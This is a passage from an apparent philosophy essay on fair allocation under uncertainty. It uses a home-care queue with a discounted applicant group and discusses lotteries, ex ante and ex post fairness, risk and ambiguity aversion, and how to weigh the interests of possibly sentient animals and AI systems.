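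The stricter requirement also causes a problem for alternating doubt. Over ten rounds, "the person whom the first coin toss would favour" can expect about 5.2 from tosses and only 5 from the ranking, so the ranking is no longer better under every description. Steuwer's theory avoids this problem by relying on chances that exist independently of anyone's knowledge. B has no chance under the ranking, whatever name the agency uses, and nobody is yet the person whom a future toss will favour. But this solution works only if such chances exist, which Rüger doubts.

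### Why not toss the coin again?

If tossing a coin is better than simply giving the good to one person, it might seem that one should toss again as soon as the coin has landed. The winner is now certain to get the good, which is the situation Diamond wanted to avoid. Every further toss would create the same problem.

Larry Epstein and Uzi Segal proposed a formula for social welfare in 1992 that allows for Diamond's preference. Bardier and colleagues include it among theories that take account of equal chances by giving up expected utility for society. The formula is quadratic, so it can multiply people's expected utilities as well as add them. A simple example, with E for each person's expected utility, is:

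social value = E(A) + E(B) + E(A) × E(B)

In Diamond's case, this gives a score of 1 for handing the good to one person and 1.25 for tossing a coin. When the doubt alternates, the ranking scores 1.25 and the coin toss about 1.18. When the doubt always falls on B, the toss still scores about 1.18 but the ranking scores only 1. If the product's weight were below about 0.22 instead of 1, the ranking would score higher in both cases.

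Judged from before the first toss, a second toss adds nothing to this score, because each person has a 50% chance either way. The formula favours endless tossing only if society ignores the first toss and calculates again from the beginning. *When Fair Isn't Fair* retells a story that the economist Mark Machina used to defend sticking to the original judgement. A mother with one treat tosses a coin to decide which of her two children, Abby or Ben, gets it. Abby wins, and Ben points out that by his mother's own reasoning another toss would be better. She replies, "sorry kid, you had your chance". An agency could say the same to someone who had lost a draw for a care place, but not to a B applicant whom the ranking had never given a chance.

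### When the weaker claim wins

A weighted lottery will sometimes give the good to the person who needs it less. With claims of 1 and 0.9, this happens in about 47% of draws, but the lottery loses less than 5% of the expected benefit. The loss grows when claims differ more and when many people have weak claims.

In the first home-care example, applicants had expected benefits of 9.2, 7.6, 4.4 or 2.8 points, with a quarter of applicants at each level. Suppose the agency has only a few places and gives everyone a chance in proportion to their expected benefit. Half the places go to group B, and a B applicant with high need has about 78% of the chance of an equally needy A applicant, instead of no chance. But about 30% of the places go to people whom the form marks as low need, and the average benefit of a place drops from 9.2 points to about 7.1.

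If the agency limited the draw to people marked as high need, the average would be about 8.5 points. This would sacrifice much less benefit, but B applicants with high need whom the form had marked wrongly would get no chance. Jain and colleagues define a fair draw more loosely than Broome's proportional rule does. They require only that stronger claims get better chances and that everyone with a claim gets some chance. A lottery could meet this definition with almost no loss of benefit by giving B one chance in a thousand, but this would barely answer B's complaint. How large a chance B should get depends on how much weight B's claim has against the lost benefit, and the argument against a sudden drop to zero does not determine that weight.

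Critics of Broome also say that nobody can measure claims precisely enough to set the odds. Jain and colleagues reply that any allocation method, including maximising total benefit, requires similarly uncertain judgements. They argue that this uncertainty is a reason to randomise, because using a fixed ranking means treating the estimates behind it as more certain than they are.

### How people divide chances

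James Andreoni and colleagues tested people's views of fair chances with 702 participants at the University of California, San Diego. Each task involved two poor Kenyan families and twenty lottery tickets. One ticket would win a $10 donation for the family that held it. A computer divided ten tickets between the families, often unevenly, and the participant then divided the other ten. If the computer had given eight tickets to one family and two to the other, the participant could equalise the families' chances by giving two to the first and eight to the second.

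Most people did something like this when they chose before the draw. In some tasks, the experimenters then told them that one of their own ten tickets had won, without saying which, and let them change their allocation. This ruled out the computer's tickets, and many participants then split their own five and five. In the main group of 71 people, participants revised 68% of their choices, and 71% of the revisions were to an even split. Across the four main treatments, 44% of the pairs of choices went from equalising the overall chances to equalising the remaining ones. Only 17% equalised the overall chances and then left the tickets alone. One family still won the whole prize, so even the later choice equalised chances, not money.

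These revisions undo the equality that participants first chose. Suppose one family holds all ten of the computer's tickets and the other gets all ten of the participant's. If the participant plans to split those tickets whenever one of them wins, the first family has a 75% chance of the prize. Andreoni and colleagues therefore tested whether people regarded their change of mind as a mistake. When participants could give up the chance to revise, they did so in 41% of choices and kept it in 30%. But those who had switched this way at every earlier opportunity chose to keep the option more than half the time and gave it up 17% of the time.

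Another 46 participants had to give revision instructions before they knew anything about the draw. In 57% of cases, they told the experimenters to divide their tickets evenly if one of those tickets won. Andreoni and colleagues conclude that the most common attitude is a simple rule of treating the families equally in whatever situation one faces. They leave open whether people overlook how this changes the original chances or knowingly accept it.

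The participants were also willing to give up money for equal chances, though the money would have gone to the families. The experimenters offered to enlarge the prize if a participant gave all ten tickets to the family they had favoured less. Participants refused an extra 10 cents in 75% of cases, and raising the offer to 50 cents made only a modest difference. They still refused an extra $5, which would have made the prize 50% larger, in 47% of cases. By comparison, the coin toss between A and B gives up 5% of the total expected benefit.

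This is some evidence that people would accept some loss to give B a chance. But the experiment made the two families look equally deserving, and each would have gained the same amount from the prize. The participants also had no stake in the result, unlike an A applicant who would lose a place because of a lottery.

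## Whether the outcome is fair once the facts are known

The home-care agency can also judge its rule ex post, by who will end up with what. The economist Marc Fleurbaey and the philosopher Alex Voorhoeve argue that judging this way can justify rejecting a policy even when it offers everyone better prospects.

### Three medicines for two children

In *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012) imagine two ten-year-olds, Adam and Bill, who will soon go blind. A stranger, Teresa, can make one medicine and give it to both. Full sight is worth 1, a considerable impairment 0.8 and a severe impairment 0.65.

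| Medicine | Result | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.8 for each child | 0.8 for each |
| Risky | 1 for one child and 0.65 for the other, with even odds as to which | 0.825 for each |
| Known loser | 1 for Adam and 0.65 for Bill | 1 for Adam, 0.65 for Bill |

Suppose Teresa must choose between the equal medicine and the one with a known loser. The second produces slightly more in total, 1.65 against 1.6, but Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve assume that she rightly cares enough about the worse-off child to choose the equal medicine.

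Suppose Teresa's options are the equal medicine and the risky one. The risky medicine gives each child better prospects, so the ex ante Pareto principle favours it. But Teresa knows that it will leave one child with 1 and the other with 0.65. If she knew which child would lose, she would choose the equal medicine, whether that child was Adam or Bill. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve conclude that she should choose the equal medicine even without knowing who will lose. Under their principle of full information, someone who would rightly rank two options the same way whatever the facts turned out to be should already rank them that way.

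Teresa might want to tell the losing child that she did the best she could for him with the information she had. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve reply by imagining that each child has a guardian who cares only about that child. If the guardians knew no more than Teresa, both would approve the risky medicine, but only because neither would know whose child will lose. A guardian who knew the result would serve the child better, and if both guardians knew it, the losing child's guardian would object.

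### Lotteries when the result is known

The principle also covers ties, where it amounts to State Dominance. This seems to rule out Diamond's preference for a coin toss, because the risky medicine and the medicine with a known loser always produce the same pattern of sight.

Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve say the answer depends on why lotteries are fair. Some philosophers think a lottery is fair only because it prevents favouritism. On that view, if Teresa is already known to be impartial, she has no reason to prefer the risky medicine to the one with a known loser. Others think chances themselves should be shared out fairly. If a child had an even chance of full sight and lost, a complete description of the outcome should include that chance, much as Broome proposed. Teresa would then prefer the risky medicine to the one with a known loser even if she knew everything, because the child who lost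 would have had a fair chance.

A fair chance could even make the risky medicine better than the equal one, if it reduces the unfairness of the result enough. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve leave open whether it does. But a B applicant whom the ranking excludes has no place and never had a chance of one.

### Applying the argument to a group discount

The principle of full information gives no guidance when different facts would favour different options. If only Adam needed treatment, Teresa would want the risky medicine knowing that it would turn out well for him, and the safe one knowing that the risky one would turn out badly. The same is true when both children need treatment and the risky medicine will turn out either well for both or badly for both.

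Shared uncertainty about a group's interests usually creates this kind of problem. In the companionship example, there is a 60% chance that members of the religious community want company. The agency has ten visits to divide between one member and another applicant who certainly wants company. A person who wants company has a well-being of 0 without visits, and each visit adds 1 point. A person who does not want company has a well-being of 10 with or without visits. The table gives the other applicant's well-being first and the member's second.

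| Allocation | The member wants company | The member does not want company |
|---|---|---|
| All ten visits to the other applicant | 10 and 0 | 10 and 10 |
| Five visits each | 5 and 5 | 5 and 10 |

If the member wants company, dividing the ten visits equally produces the same total benefit as giving them all to the other applicant, so anyone who knew this and cared about equality would divide them. If the member doesn't want company, giving all ten to the other applicant harms nobody, and dividing them wastes five. So only a member who wants company can say that a fully informed agency would have acted differently, and the agency doesn't know whether this member does.

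To decide, the agency has to weigh the two possibilities. Fleurbaey (2009), in *Assessing risky social situations*, proposes first converting each possible result into its equally distributed equivalent. This is the level of well-being that, if everyone had it, would be as good as the actual distribution. The agency then takes the expected value of those levels. Bovens (2014), in *Evaluating risky prospects*, represents a mild aversion to inequality by averaging the square roots of people's well-being and squaring the result:

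equivalent = ((√u₁ + √u₂) / 2)²

Here u₁ and u₂ are the two people's levels of well-being. A result of 10 and 0 is equivalent to 2.5 for each person, while 5 and 10 is equivalent to about 7.3. Giving all the visits to the other applicant scores 0.6 × 2.5 + 0.4 × 10, or 5.5. Dividing them scores about 5.9, even though it reduces the expected benefit of the visits from 10 points to 8. The two allocations would score the same if the chance that the member wants company were about 52%.

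Whether the outcome is fair depends on how much inequality matters. Under the same formula, Teresa's unequal medicine scores 0.816 and the equal one 0.8, so Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve's example requires a stronger aversion to inequality than the formula includes.

Uncertainty about individual needs leads to a different result. Suppose the agency has 100 places, and the intake form has marked 100 applicants from each group as high need. About 90 of those in group A and 70 of those in group B actually are. The agency doesn't know which ones, but it can foresee the proportions, much as Teresa can. If it follows the ranking, all 100 places go to group A, and about 90 of them go to people with high need. If it gives each group 50 places at random, about 80 do. Someone who knew everyone's needs and cared only about how many needy people got help would nearly always prefer the ranking.

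Teresa's argument does not apply to this case because the agency has no equivalent of the equal medicine. Nobody can have half a place, so dividing places randomly between the groups changes who goes without but not how many. The argument applies better when the agency can divide hours of care between people, or when the same people compete repeatedly. Giving A ten goods and B none is less equal than giving them five each, and the agency can foresee this without knowing anything more about them.

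### Information the agency could have had

With full information, the agency could fill all 100 places from the 160 people with high need, so it would not have to choose between following the ranking and dividing the places at random. This would raise the total benefit from about 920 points to 1,000. If the agency drew lots among those 160 people, about 44 places would go to group B instead of none.

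Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve discuss a version of their example in which Teresa doesn't know which child will lose but could find out easily and at no cost. They think she obviously should find out. If she doesn't, and Bill loses, she can't justify the choice to him by pointing out that his equally uninformed guardian thought it was in his interest. For the home-care agency, this means an accurate discount may still be unjustified if the agency could easily have reduced the uncertainty behind it.

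An agency that looks only at total benefit can overlook whether its allocation is fair. Suppose a better translation made the form 90% accurate for group B, the same as for A. High-need marks would then mean the same in both groups, and a draw among the 200 marked applicants would give B about half the places instead of none. But the average benefit of a place would still be 9.2 points, the same as when every place went to A, so total benefit would give the agency no reason to pay for the translation. Any duty to pay for it must come from what the agency owes to the people it turns away.

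Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve's argument establishes a duty to find out the facts only when the information is free, and translating and testing a form costs money that could pay for care. Frick's view that there are reasonable limits on what finding out should cost seems right here. It is hard to justify refusing a translation that costs as much as two places and serves hundreds of applicants, but a long clinical assessment of everyone might use up most of the budget.

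### Gains at another person's expense

In the argument so far, inequality has counted as a reason for complaint in itself. But in *Risk and the Unfairness of Some Being Better Off at the Expense of Others*, Rowe (2019) argues that inequality gives someone a complaint only if another person is better off at their expense.

Rowe uses the same values as Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve. Two children, Ann and Bill, can have a safe treatment worth 0.8 or a risky one worth 1 or 0.65 with equal probability. If their risks are independent, Rowe would give both children the risky treatment. Ann may recover while Bill goes blind, but her recovery does not depend on his loss, since both could have recovered. But if exactly one of them would recover with the risky treatment, the other can say that someone gained through their loss, and Rowe would choose the safe treatment.

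This distinction is harder to accept when many people are involved. If 500 children take independent risks, about half will go blind, which is almost the same result as a draw that selects exactly 250. Rowe would still allow the independent risks. The philosopher Roger Crisp would choose the safe treatment because he thinks a benefit matters more when it goes to someone worse off. Otsuka and Voorhoeve would make the same choice, but out of concern for equality.

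Rowe's view does avoid a problem with Fleurbaey's method. Suppose Bob has a well-being of 2 whatever happens, and Ann can have either 2 for certain or an even chance of 4 or 0. The two options have the same expected value for Ann, and Bob has nothing at stake. But with the square-root formula, the gamble scores about 1.7 and the safe option 2, because Ann might end up better or worse off than Bob. Even a gamble slightly in Ann's favour would score below the safe option. Fleurbaey points out that the dead are in Bob's position, so their past well-being could affect which risks living people should take. He replies that it is reasonable to worry about falling below the level of earlier generations. Rowe doesn't need that reply, because only Ann's interests are at stake.

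Scarce goods meet Rowe's condition. He compares drawing straws for a scarce good, where one person's loss is another's win, with having each person toss a separate coin, where the results are independent. Separate coins could produce too many winners or none, so an agency with a fixed number of places cannot rely on them. Whenever it gives a place to one applicant, another has to go without.

In a large queue, any two applicants' results are only weakly connected. If the agency drew lots among 1,000 people, the correlation between two people's results would be about −0.001. Rowe thinks the complaint weakens as this negative correlation does, so one loser would have almost no complaint about one particular winner. The two groups' results, however, remain completely connected, because every extra place for A is one fewer for B. With a group discount, the conflict also exists before anyone knows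 the results, because the rule that is better for A applicants is worse for B applicants.

But an A applicant who loses to a B applicant in a lottery can make the same complaint. Rowe also thinks a complaint is stronger if the person would have done better under another option. His example is Cara, who loses a coin toss for £1,000, which then goes to David. She is worse off than David, but no worse off than if nobody had tossed the coin. Likewise, a rejected B applicant is no worse off than if the home-care programme did not exist, but worse off than under a rule that would have given them a place. Rowe's view supports dividing hours of care so that nobody gains through another's loss. It helps less in deciding who should get a place that the agency can't divide.

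### Equal risks and the danger of catastrophe

Two policies with the same expected loss can distribute it differently. One may make a few people certain to lose, while another may expose everyone to a small risk, either separately or all together. Steuwer calls the view that such differences should not matter "equal treatment for equal statistical loss".

Ralph Keeney described one difficulty with this view in *Equity and Public Risk* (1980). Suppose one person is certain to die and another is safe. Giving each of them an independent 50% risk is fairer, and the expected number of deaths is still one, but both now have a 25% chance of dying together. Keeney showed that a preference for equalising risks conflicts with an aversion to catastrophes. *Technical Note—Equity and Public Risk* later reported that most members of the public, given a similar choice, seemed to care more about avoiding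 catastrophe.

Keeney's result assumes that the risks are independent. *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World* (Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich, 2017) starts with two people whose independent risks of death are 1/2 and 1/4, which gives a 1/8 chance that both die. If a policy equalises the risks at 3/8 each, the chance that both die can stay at 1/8, fall to zero or rise to 3/8, depending on how the risks are connected. *Evaluating life or death prospects* (Luc Bovens and Fleurbaey, 2012) also studies dependent risks and finds that when the only possible outcomes are life and death, there are more ways to satisfy ex ante and ex post aims together than in the general case.

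A lottery for care places is one way to equalise chances without Keeney's problem. The number of losers is the same every time, so making the chances fairer doesn't risk a disaster.

An objection to the group discount has to be about who bears the losses, because splitting the goods equally would not reduce the risk of catastrophe. In the earlier example, the uncertainty about interests was shared across 100 claimants, so there was an 80% chance that the system overrode all 100 of their claims when it gave the 100 goods to their competitors. But the 100 competitors had full claims too. An equal split would have overridden 50 of their certain claims and 50 uncertain ones. There would still have been an 80% chance of overriding 100 claims, and otherwise the system would have overridden 50 instead of none. Someone who counted only overridden claims would therefore prefer to let the discounted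 group bear all the losses.

### Which patterns of loss are worse

Bovens compares three patterns of risk from contaminated food. Each affects three people and has the same expected loss. The risk can be correlated, so that there is a one-in-three chance that all three die. It can be anti-correlated, so that exactly one dies and each is equally likely to be the victim. Or it can be focused on one person, who is certain to die. The worst pattern depends on what a policymaker wants to avoid:

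| Concern | Worst pattern or patterns |
|---|---|
| Unequal outcomes | Anti-correlated and focused |
| Many people dying at once | Correlated |
| Unequal chances | Focused |
| Risk to each individual | Correlated and anti-correlated |

A group discount focuses the loss on B, and when one uncertainty affects the whole group, the losses within B are also correlated. Focusing a loss is not always wrong. Bovens gives the example of an admissions test that selects the two best of three applicants. If the test is reliable, the weakest applicant is certain to lose, which is better than leaving the result to chance. The home-care agency could defend its ranking in the same way if it focused the losses on people with low need. But in the first example it excludes every B applicant, even though 70% of the B applicants marked as high need really have high need.

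Fleurbaey doubts that catastrophes deserve special weight. He compares hazards that put each of two people at a 50% risk of death. His method ranks a hazard that is certain to kill exactly one of them as the worst, independent risks as less bad, and a hazard that kills both or neither as the least bad. This last hazard creates no inequality between the two and gives the best chance that nobody dies. He thinks people who fear it more may be worried that a disaster would endanger later generations. That worry could justify extra caution about a pandemic but has little to do with a care queue.

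### Doubt about whether anyone is there

In *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss*, Zameska (2025) gives another reason to treat equal expected losses differently. Suppose someone must either fire a revolver once at a person, with a bullet in one of its six chambers, or destroy a closed box that has a one-in-six chance of containing a person. Each option has a one-in-six chance of causing a death. Zameska thinks a contractualist should destroy the box.

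The argument is that contractualists owe justification to actual people. If the box contains someone, the two potential victims have equally strong objections, and either choice is justifiable. If the box is empty, firing the revolver puts a real person at risk without protecting anyone. So destroying the box is justifiable either way, while firing the revolver may not be.

The conclusion becomes less plausible when the box might hold 100 people, because the same reasoning seems to favour destroying it. Zameska replies that contractualists generally have trouble explaining why numbers matter, even when no risk is involved. This may be true, but it doesn't make the conclusion easier to accept.

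Zameska's argument does not justify the home-care discount. The agency knows that B applicants exist and that it owes them a justification, and it is unsure only how much a refusal will harm them. They are therefore like the person facing the revolver, whose objection Zameska would not discount just because the harm is uncertain. The argument might support discounting a claim when nobody knows whether anyone exists to make it, and Zameska suggests that contractualists could develop such a discount.

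A claim can still count after a justified discount. In *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, Francis (2024) imagines a one-in-10,000 chance that eight million New Yorkers will all die, while 100 Texans face certain death. A rescuer can either remove the New Yorkers' risk or save the Texans. Some philosophers think that trivial claims should never count against serious ones, and on the standard versions of that view, each New Yorker's claim is too small to count. Francis argues that a claim against death should count however small the risk, and would save the New Yorkers because this prevents 800 expected deaths instead of 100. If Francis is right, doubt about a group's interests can reduce the weight of its members' claims, but an AI system should not ignore those claims because each one has become small.

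### What the choice means for policy

Adler and Sanchirico argue that anyone who judges policies only by people's well-being, and cares how equally it is distributed, should judge ex post, once the facts are known. They show that every such view will sometimes reject a policy that improves everyone's prospects. For example, residents may accept payment to live near a toxic waste site because each expects to gain. On an ex post view, their agreement does not settle whether the site is acceptable, because a few of them may become seriously ill. The choice between ex ante and ex post judgement affects many areas of law, including spending on protection against terrorism, social insurance and compensation for pain and suffering.

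Adler and Sanchirico do not treat fairness as a separate reason, so on their approach a group discount matters only through its effects on well-being. If 100 otherwise equally well-off people each lose one place, it makes no difference whether they all belong to group B. It does matter if B applicants are already worse off, or if the same people lose repeatedly. An agency using this approach would need to know about applicants' lives outside the queue, and home-care assessments may not record enough to show who is worse off overall.

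Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve apply their argument to breast cancer screening. In 2009, the US Preventive Services Task Force advised against routine mammograms for women in their forties because it judged that the expected harms to each woman slightly outweighed the expected benefits. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve accept that a doctor acting for one woman should follow her expected interest. But they think the Task Force also had a duty to consider how health would be distributed among women, including those who would die early without screening. It might therefore be right to take resources from services that help every woman a little and use them to make screening less burdensome, even if this made each woman's prospects slightly worse.

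A public home-care agency has a similar responsibility for all its applicants, so it could justify spending part of its budget on better assessments for group B even if this left fewer places overall. But in the screening example, all the women share the burden and have some chance of benefiting. In home care, most of the burden would fall on A applicants, and the agency could not tell them that the change might one day help them, because they already have a form that works for them.

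## When the doubt is whether the group has interests at all

People deciding how to treat crabs, insects or AI systems are often unsure whether these can be helped or harmed at all, a doubt the home-care agency never has about its B applicants. Many philosophers think the answer depends on sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, such as pleasure and pain. On this view, if crabs are not sentient, nothing can go well or badly for them. If one healthy adult crab is sentient, the others of its species almost certainly are too, so nearly all the uncertainty is shared across the species.

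### Three principles

In *The Moral Problem of Other Minds*, Sebo (2018) compared three ways of treating a being that might be sentient. An incautionary principle permits people to treat it as non-sentient. A precautionary principle requires them to treat it as sentient. An expected value principle requires them to multiply the chance that it is sentient by the moral value it would have if it were. Suppose a treatment is worth 10 points to any sentient patient, and an animal has a 10% chance of being sentient. The animal's interest in the treatment counts for 0 points under the first principle, 10 under the second and 1 under the third.

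One reason to ignore uncertain interests is that precautions restrict people's freedom. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2025), in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, trace this concern to John Stuart Mill, who worried that society could forbid almost anything if speculative harms were enough to justify a ban. But nobody can prove that anyone else is conscious, so a rule that ignored every doubtful case would ignore other people too. Confident denials of consciousness have also led to mistreatment. Doctors intubated Kate Bainbridge without sedation for months because they wrongly assumed she was unconscious. Sebo concludes that this rule, the incautionary principle, is less plausible than the other two.

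The case for treating possible sentience as certain rests on the harm each mistake would do. Shriver (2020), in *The Role of Neuroscience in Precise, Precautionary, and Probabilistic Accounts of Sentience*, gives the example of lobsters, which cooks routinely boil alive. If lobsters feel pain, this causes a vast amount of suffering. If they do not, protecting them wastes some money and effort. This argument is persuasive when a precaution requires little sacrifice, but less so when protecting one claimant means another goes untreated. If possible sentience counted as certain, an animal with a 10% chance of sentience would tie with a person for the last dose of a medicine. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong add that caution alone does not settle which mistake to avoid. A fishing ban is cautious about fish, but someone more worried about people who catch and eat fish could call it cautious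 to wait for better evidence.

Multiplying by the probability accounts for the strength of the evidence. Dung (2022), in *Why the Epistemic Objection Against Using Sentience as Criterion of Moral Status is Flawed*, applies this to AI, so that if a system has a 50% chance of being sentient, its suffering should count half as much as suffering that is certain. But there is no agreed way to estimate that probability. Sebo also accepts that both the precautionary and the expected value principles make morality more demanding than most people think, and leave people more often unsure what they ought to do.

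Precaution and probability weighting can be used together. Shriver imagines a firefighter who can save only one group of animals from a burning research facility: 10 cows, 15 chickens, 50 fish or 70 ants. Each rescued animal would live comfortably for two more months. If the firefighter treats them all as certainly sentient and values their lives equally, the firefighter should save the ants because they are the largest group. But if the chances of sentience are 95% for cows, 90% for chickens, 70% for fish and 10% for ants, the expected number of sentient animals saved is 9.5, 13.5, 35 and 7 respectively, and the firefighter should save the fish. Shriver recommends precaution for basic legal protections and probabilities for trade-offs like this one. Dung similarly uses precaution to decide which animals and AI systems to consider at all, then weighs their interests by probability.

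### Birch's precautionary framework

The philosopher Jonathan Birch has proposed a way to take precautions without treating every possible interest as certain. *Animal sentience and the precautionary principle* argues that animal protection law should cover a whole order of animals if good experiments find at least one credible sign of sentience in at least one of its species. Hermit crabs, for example, seem to weigh the strength of an electric shock against the quality of the shell they would leave behind. That would be a reason to protect lobsters too, since they belong to the same order. Under this rule, strong evidence about one species helps its relatives, whereas in home care, group membership lowers the estimates of high-need B applicants.

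Birch's book *The Edge of Sentience* (2024) extends the approach to brain-injured patients, human fetuses, lab-grown brain tissue and AI. A being is a "sentience candidate" if the evidence shows a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore, and is detailed enough to help people design precautions. Birch says in *Précis of The Edge of Sentience* (2025) that failing to consider precautions for a candidate is negligent. Panels of citizens would then judge whether each proposed precaution is permissible in principle, adequate, reasonably necessary and consistent with other policies. Birch counts octopuses, crabs and adult insects as candidates, but spiders and insect larvae only as priorities for further investigation.

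This approach has already influenced the law. In 2021, Birch led a review that recommended including octopuses, crabs and their relatives in British animal welfare legislation, and the government agreed. The review used four criteria about the nervous system and four about behaviour. *Defending and refining the Birch et al. (2021) precautionary framework* (Fischer, Gottlieb and colleagues, 2025) argues for these criteria, with some revisions.

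The framework does not multiply a candidate's interests by a probability, but a panel could still give them less weight when it decides what is proportionate. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong expect human panels to strongly favour humans. They also note that some of the animals awaiting investigation may be just as sentient as the candidates but less studied. A group could therefore go unprotected because nobody has funded the research. Sebo (2024), in *The Edge of the Moral Circle*, prefers an explicit threshold: any being with at least a one-in-a-thousand chance of mattering deserves some consideration. This threshold leaves open whether a being with a higher chance should get more.

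### Losing to one person and outweighing one person

Under the expected value principle, a human always takes priority over an animal with a 10% chance of sentience if the treatment would benefit both equally were the animal sentient. A treatment worth 10 points to the human then has an expected value of 1 point for the animal. The animal would take priority only if, assuming it is sentient, it would gain more than ten times as much as the human. A hospital that faced a hundred choices between equal benefits would treat the human every time.

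Now suppose the hospital can treat either one human or a thousand of these animals. If each patient would gain 10 points and the hospital adds up the gains, the animals' expected benefit is 1,000 × 0.1 × 10, or 1,000 points, compared with 10 for the human. Eleven animals would be enough to outweigh the human. The same 90% discount means that one animal always loses to one human when their gains are equal, but it barely matters when the animals greatly outnumber the people.

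Rethink Priorities' *Risk Aversion in Wild Animal Welfare* notes that the most abundant wild animals have relatively low and vague probabilities of sentience. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong estimate that there are about 10 billion billion insects. If insects have a 10% chance of being sentient, and a sentient insect has a millionth of a human's capacity for pleasure and pain, their combined interests would outweigh those of all humans by about a hundred to one. Sebo uses the term "rebugnant conclusion" for the idea that a large enough insect population could matter more than humanity.

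Future AI systems could have the same effect. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong imagine a planet covered in server farms with a 1% chance of hosting a hundred trillion happy AI minds. The expected number of happy minds is a trillion, over a hundred times the human population. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong don't say whether people should accept such conclusions or reject the principles that lead to them. Someone who rejects adding up many small claims, as some contractualists do, can avoid the conclusion without changing the probabilities.

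Because the same doubt applies to all thousand animals, there is a 90% chance that treating them helps none of them and a 10% chance that it helps them all. A decision-maker who cares about risk may therefore want to know more than the expected benefit.

### How attitudes to risk change the ranking

In a 2026 commentary on Birch's book, Żuradzki asks for a clearer distinction between kinds of risk aversion, because different kinds can support different policies. Clatterbuck's *Prioritizing animals of uncertain sentience*, a report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, shows how much these kinds can differ by comparing two projects. One would raise the welfare of each of 100 million farmed shrimp from −0.01 to 0. The other would raise the welfare of each of 1,000 people from 10 to 50. In the example, the shrimp have a 10% chance of being sentient. The table gives the value of each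 project compared with doing nothing.

| Attitude to risk | Help the shrimp | Help the people |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 100,000 | 40,000 |
| Averse to the worst outcomes | 190,000 | 40,000 |
| Averse to making no difference | 10,000 | 40,000 |

If the shrimp are sentient, helping them is worth a million points. The chance that they are is 10%, so a risk-neutral decision-maker values the project at a tenth of that. Clatterbuck represents both kinds of risk aversion by squaring the probability of the better result. For someone who fears the worst outcomes, the better result is that the shrimp feel nothing, so its probability falls from 90% to 81% and the probability that they suffer rises from 10% to 19%. For someone who fears wasting the money, the better result is that the project helps, so its probability falls from 10% to 1%.

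The same 10% counts as 19% or as 1%, depending on which risk worries the decision-maker. Under either attitude, a human would still take priority over a single animal if both stood to benefit equally. The ranking also depends heavily on the initial probability. If the chance of shrimp sentience were above 20%, even someone averse to making no difference would help the shrimp. Rethink Priorities' own rough estimate averages about 43%. Clatterbuck also considers a project for a million chickens, which have a 90% chance of sentience and more at stake individually than shrimp. That project ranks first under all three attitudes.

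Someone who wants to reduce the risk of making no difference might spread money across several kinds of animal. If five kinds each had an independent 10% chance of sentience, there would be a 41% chance that at least one was sentient. But if the sentience of all five depended on the same fact about simple nervous systems, the chance would stay at 10%. Clatterbuck points out that the independence of these chances depends partly on whether sentience evolved separately in each group.

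Critics, including the philosopher Hilary Greaves, object that people who care about making a difference are thinking about their own role rather than how the world goes. Clatterbuck replies that one can also care, impartially, about how many possible futures turn out better than the status quo. That attitude may be reasonable for a donor, but it is harder for a public body to defend, because it reduces the weight of a possible victim from 10% to 1% even though the evidence has not changed.

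People can also be averse to ambiguity, which means they avoid bets whose probabilities are poorly known. In Clatterbuck's example, Matt has seen a coin land heads in about half of a thousand tosses, while Pat knows nothing about the coin. Both think heads has a 50% chance, and both can choose between a certain $1 and a bet that wins $10 on heads and loses $5 on tails. The bet has an expected value of $2.50, but Pat may prefer the dollar. Similarly, an ambiguity-averse decision-maker might help humans instead of shrimp, or pay for research into shrimp sentience. If the decision-maker just helps the humans, shrimp face a second discount on top of the 90%, much like the penalty a risk-averse employer applies to a worker with an unreliable test score.

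### The two-envelopes problem

The expected weight of an animal's welfare also depends on the unit of measurement. Suppose a chicken's pain is equally likely to matter as much as a similar human pain or one hundredth as much. If the human pain is the unit, the chicken's pain has an expected value of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.01, or 0.505. If the chicken's pain is the unit, the human pain has an expected value of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 100, or 50.5.

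Whether relieving ten chickens takes priority over relieving one human depends on the unit used. In human units, relieving the chickens is worth 5.05 and relieving the human is worth 1, so the chickens come first. In chicken units, relieving the chickens is worth 10 and relieving the human is worth 50.5, so the human comes first. Both calculations use the same probabilities and possible ratios. The results differ because in human units the possibility of equal importance counts for much more than the possibility of a hundredfold difference, and in chicken units it counts for much less.

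Philosophers call this the two-envelopes problem, after a puzzle in which similar reasoning seems to favour swapping one sealed envelope of money for another, whichever you hold. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, raised it in 2018 as a difficulty for comparing charities that help humans with those that help animals. It also affects the simpler example of an animal with a 10% chance of sentience. The animal's welfare has an expected weight of 0.1 only if human welfare is the unit. If the animal's welfare were the unit, we would have a 90% chance of dividing by zero, and the human's expected weight would be infinite or undefined.

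When the doubt is whether a group has interests at all, there is a good argument for using the human unit. People know from their own experience how bad pain is, but they doubt whether anything similar happens in a crab. Learning more about crabs might reveal more pain in the world, but it would not change how much a human's pain matters. This argument works best for factual doubts about sentience. It works less well when people disagree about what matters (pleasure or the satisfaction of preferences, for example), because human experience then supplies several possible units with no fixed way to convert between them.

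The argument's result also depends on who applies it. Sebo's book *The Moral Circle* ends with an imagined future in which digital minds hold power and are unsure whether biological minds matter. If they used their own welfare as the unit, they would discount human interests because of that uncertainty, just as humans now discount the interests of crabs.

### Doubt and lesser importance

A system might give a crab's interests a tenth of the weight of a human's because it is uncertain whether crabs are sentient, or on the assumption that crabs matter less even if they are. In *Moral Circle Explosion*, Sebo (2022) distinguishes the question of which beings have moral standing from the question of whether all of those beings have equal moral status. Birch told 80,000 Hours in an interview that he sees no "VIP tier" among sentient beings. In his view, a crab matters in the same way a human does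 if it is sentient.

The bioethicist Baruch Brody defends animal research with another kind of discount. He accepts that, from an impersonal point of view, nobody can say why human interests should count for more. But he thinks humans may give more weight to other humans' interests, just as parents may give more weight to their own children's. Sebo, in *The Discounting Defense of Animal Research*, replies that the usual justifications for discounting do not support this.

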